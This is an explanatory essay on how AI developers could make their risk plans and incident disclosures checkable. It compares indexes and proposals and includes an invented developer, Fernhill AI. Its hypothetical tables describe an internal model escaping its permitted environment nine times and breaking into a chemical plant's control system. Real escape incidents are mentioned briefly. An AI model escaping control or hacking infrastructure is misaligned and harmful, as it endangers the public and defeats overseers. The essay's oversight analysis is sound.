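Securities law is an incomplete model for AI because it protects investors. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so a company might not have to disclose a danger to the public that is unlikely to affect its share price. But Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had met its research threshold, while Zinner found no announcement on the company's policy page. A developer should disclose such news in both places.

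### Seven entries that outsiders could check

The entries in this table are invented.

| Subject | Vague entry | Entry an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "We act when a model gives significant help with cyberattacks." | "We treat a model as dangerous if it completes 5 of our 20 test attacks without human help." |
| Tests and uncertainty | "We test our models rigorously with experts." | "We give 100 untrained volunteers the model and 100 a search engine, and publish both success rates with margins of error." |
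| Safeguards | "Strong filters prevent misuse." | "Our filters must block 98% of 10,000 attempts by hired attackers. Otherwise, only vetted customers get answers about biology." |
| Internal use | "We review internal use where appropriate." | "No employee may use a new model for research until it passes our loss-of-control tests. We publish both dates." |
| Decision-makers | "Senior leaders approve each release." | "The chief risk officer can stop a release. The chief executive can overrule this only in writing, and we publish the number of times it happens." |
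| Exceptions | "We may depart from this plan in unusual cases." | "We publish every exception within ten days, with the reason. No exception lasts more than 60 days." |
| Incidents | "We take every incident seriously." | "Every three months, we publish how many times a model left its test environment, whether or not it did any harm." |

To judge whether a numerical threshold is meaningful, a reader also needs to know how hard the 20 attacks are, perhaps from the time a professional hacker would need for each. Otherwise a company could choose attacks so difficult that its models never reach the threshold. The plan must also specify what happens when a model does reach it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

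*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers generally published test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is. Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too few attempts, too little time or poor tools. A model might complete three of 20 attacks with one attempt at each, but seven with 50 attempts at each and better tools. A company should therefore disclose the number of attempts, the tools and the time it allowed.

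A company that reports what share of attempts a safeguard blocks should also explain how quickly it detects and bans people who keep trying. If a filter blocks 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, so this figure is only an illustration. Anthropic would require companies to assess the risk that remains after all their safeguards, which is more useful than a list of the safeguards.

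For internal use, the timing of risk evaluations matters most. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate a model's risks before many employees start using it. If a company publishes the dates when it tested each model and when internal use began, readers can see which came first. Anthropic's proposed risk reports would cover internal models only if they were substantially riskier than the ones customers use. This would keep the reports short, but Anthropic would decide which models qualify.

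A plan should also state who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could do so against the wishes of the company's executives. The institute also wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. A published count of overruled recommendations would show how often leaders used that power, though it would not settle who should have it. A count of exceptions to the plan would likewise show how often the company used them. A company that used none should say so, because a false statement about following a risk plan can break the law, while silence usually does not.

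Anthropic's 2026 proposal is weakest on incidents. It improves on SB 53 by making theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody was hurt, but it keeps California's narrow rules on loss of control and deception. Anthropic published it in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Definitions are also disputed in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch think legal uncertainty there may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. A public count of all escapes would avoid most of these disputes because a company would not have to decide how serious each escape was before counting it.

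### A sample yearly update

Fernhill AI, the invented developer, finishes its yearly review on September 20, 2027. It released a model in March, raised its cyberattack threshold in May, and discovered in August that an internal model had broken into a chemical plant's control system. A useful public update might contain these entries:

| Subject | What Fernhill publishes |
|---|---|
| Tests run | Fernhill ran all 14 planned rounds, but one was 40 days late. The internal model's loss-of-control test was due on July 15 and took place on August 24. |
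| Threshold crossed | In February, 34 of 100 untrained volunteers with the March model completed a harmless substitute for making a pathogen, compared with 11 of 100 with a search engine. The threshold is 30. The margin of error runs from about 25 to 43, so Fernhill treated the threshold as crossed. |
| Safeguard that missed its target | The filter must block 98% of attempts. It blocked 98.6% in February but only 95.6% on June 14, after hired attackers found a new technique. Fernhill limited biology answers to vetted customers until July 6, when the repaired filter blocked 98.3%. |
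| Exceptions | None |
| Incidents | Models left their permitted environment nine times. Fernhill reported one case to California, the break-in discovered on August 10. |
| Approval | The chief risk officer signed the update, and the board reviewed it. |

Fernhill also prints the changed commitment beside the old text:

| | Until May 2 | May 3 to September 19 | From September 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
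| Rule | "A model is dangerous if it completes 5 of 20 test attacks." | "A model is dangerous if it completes 8 of 20 test attacks." | "A model is dangerous if it completes 5 of 20 test attacks." |
| Reason | Free software could complete one attack, and Fernhill allowed a margin of four. | Free software could now complete four attacks, and Fernhill kept the same margin. | The break-in showed that a model scoring below 8 could be dangerous. |
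| Status of the internal model, which scored 6 in April | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Dangerous |

The last row matters most because it shows that the change in May reclassified a model Fernhill was already using, and that the same model later broke into a chemical plant. Readers can then ask whether Fernhill relaxed its controls on the model in May. Without that row, the change looks like a routine adjustment to keep up with better software.

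Readers can also challenge Fernhill's reasoning, because better free software doesn't make a model that completes six attacks any less dangerous. OpenAI avoids this problem in its plan by comparing models with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

The late test measured how well the internal model could escape control, and Fernhill ran it only after the break-in. If Fernhill had run it on time, it might have noticed the danger almost four weeks before it discovered the break-in. In the June filter test, 440 of 10,000 attempts succeeded, more than twice the 200 that Fernhill allows. The filter last passed a test in February, so it could have been too weak for up to four months. Fernhill should add whether it searched its records for customers who used the new technique during that time.

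SB 53 would require Fernhill to publish its two threshold changes and the reasons for them, and to summarize the February assessment in its March transparency report. Fernhill would not have to publish the late test, the June failure or the count of nine escapes.

### Fixed dates and triggering events

A plan reviewed once a year can quickly become outdated. If Fernhill released a new model every eight weeks, it would release about six before its next review. Each would have its own transparency report, but unless Fernhill revised the plan early, it would judge them all by thresholds it had chosen with older models in mind.

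Anthropic proposes risk reports every six months, which would shorten the gap between updates, and expects that governments may need to require them more often if AI progress accelerates. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers report confidentially to the federal government on the automation of AI research every quarter and whenever something material changes, so that the people setting standards don't miss important advances between reviews.

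Event-based rules can require disclosure even sooner. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would require a company to publish a system card when it makes generally available a model that is materially more capable, in any of the main risk categories, than every model it has deployed before. The company would also need to publish one if it deployed a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability. These triggers are clearer than SB 53's "substantially modified", which each company interprets for itself. The second trigger also applies when a company removes a filter without changing the model, which a test of capability alone would miss.

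But gradual progress might never trigger the ability rule. If a company released ten models, each 3% better than the last, none might seem materially more capable than the one before. Together, they would add up to a 34% improvement (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Companies should therefore compare each new model with the last one that received a full published assessment.

The SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks requires a public company to disclose a material attack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but what counts as unreasonable is open to argument. Some companies used the same form to announce attacks they had not judged material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to use a different section of the form for those attacks, so that investors could tell which attacks were material.

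With event-based reporting alone, outsiders also cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing for eight months had nothing to report or failed to notice a problem. A scheduled report removes some of that doubt because the company has to state that nothing material changed, and someone may later prove that statement wrong.

Developers should publish any change to a commitment by the day it takes effect, and report incidents and large jumps in their models' abilities as they happen. They should also publish a full report every six months, which would reveal gradual changes and let the yearly review concentrate on whether the thresholds and safeguards still make sense.

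### Which details to withhold

Some details would help attackers, such as the steps in a test about making a pathogen, the wording that defeated a filter, or an unpatched security flaw. Others would mainly help competitors. Anthropic would forbid outside evaluators from revealing confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but Wan and colleagues give companies credit for publishing a model's architecture, its cost and the computing power used to train it. Keeping computing power secret is a particular problem because the laws use that figure to decide which models they cover.

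The right treatment depends on how long a detail stays dangerous and who needs to know it.

| Detail | Danger of publishing it | Best treatment | What the public can still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a pathogen test | They could help someone make a weapon | Permanent redaction | The score, the number of steps and who designed the test |
| Wording that defeated a filter | Attackers could copy it | Delay until the company has fixed the filter | The failure rate immediately |
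| Layout of security systems | Thieves could look for weak points | Confidential filing | The kinds of attacker the defenses should stop |
| Methods that speed up AI research | Competitors could adopt them | Confidential filing | The overall rate of acceleration |
| Questions in an ordinary coding test | Developers could train models on them | Delay until the company retires the test | A few sample questions and the score |

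Delaying publication works when the danger is temporary. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give its maker 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. AI developers could do the same with weaknesses in their filters, provided they set a date, because a delay without one can easily become permanent. A company should never publish instructions for making a pathogen, because they will remain dangerous.

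Confidential filing is better for details that officials need but the public does not. Anthropic proposes that companies describe their security publicly in general terms and give an agency detailed documents on request. Companies would also tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they had found by attacking their own systems, and how far they had got in fixing them.

The main argument against withholding information is that companies can use the exceptions that permit it to hide embarrassing results. Secrecy may also protect a weak safeguard only briefly, because attackers can find its flaws by trial and error. Meanwhile, independent researchers who might have suggested a repair never see how the safeguard works. Nobody has measured these trade-offs well. Wan and colleagues say researchers still need to determine the downsides of transparency and when it truly conflicts with other values.

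A company can at least explain each redaction in more detail than "Removed for security reasons," which gives readers almost no information. Fernhill could write, "We removed two paragraphs about a flaw in our login system. We will publish them by January 15, 2028. They do not change our estimate of the risk." An outside evaluator could check the claim about risk immediately, and everyone else could check whether Fernhill published the paragraphs on time.

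The public version of Anthropic's August risk report withheld more than it needed to. Readers could not tell how close Anthropic was to its research threshold, so the report fell short of the standard the company had proposed in June. If Anthropic had described the acceleration as just under a factor of two, instead of less than two, competitors would have learned very little about how it achieved the speedup.

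### Two indexes of current practice

Two large indexes grade companies on what they disclose. In the latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. Several indicators correspond to items a risk plan needs, including risk thresholds, evidence that safeguards work, change logs and incident reporting.

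The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

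The drop in the average exaggerates the decline, because the researchers substantially revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some disclosure did get worse. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index measures openness, not safety. IBM's near-perfect score has little bearing on catastrophic risk because its models are much less capable than OpenAI's. Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own reports for the index and six, including Anthropic, whose reports the researchers compiled. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. The results are also old for this industry. The researchers examined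 OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and they finished scoring before SB 53 took effect.

The Future of Life Institute published the latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey. The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
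|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies scored at least as high on sharing information as on their risk plans. Reviewers found that companies had published fuller plans as American and European deadlines approached, but the plans sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers. They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting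 replacement.

The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score only 0.02 points below the 2.3 that a C+ represents, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The reviewers could also decide how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they disagreed. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, which campaigns for stricter AI laws. None of this makes the grades wrong, but an index that judges companies' transparency would be stronger if it published each reviewer's scores without names.

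eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the attack on Hugging Face.
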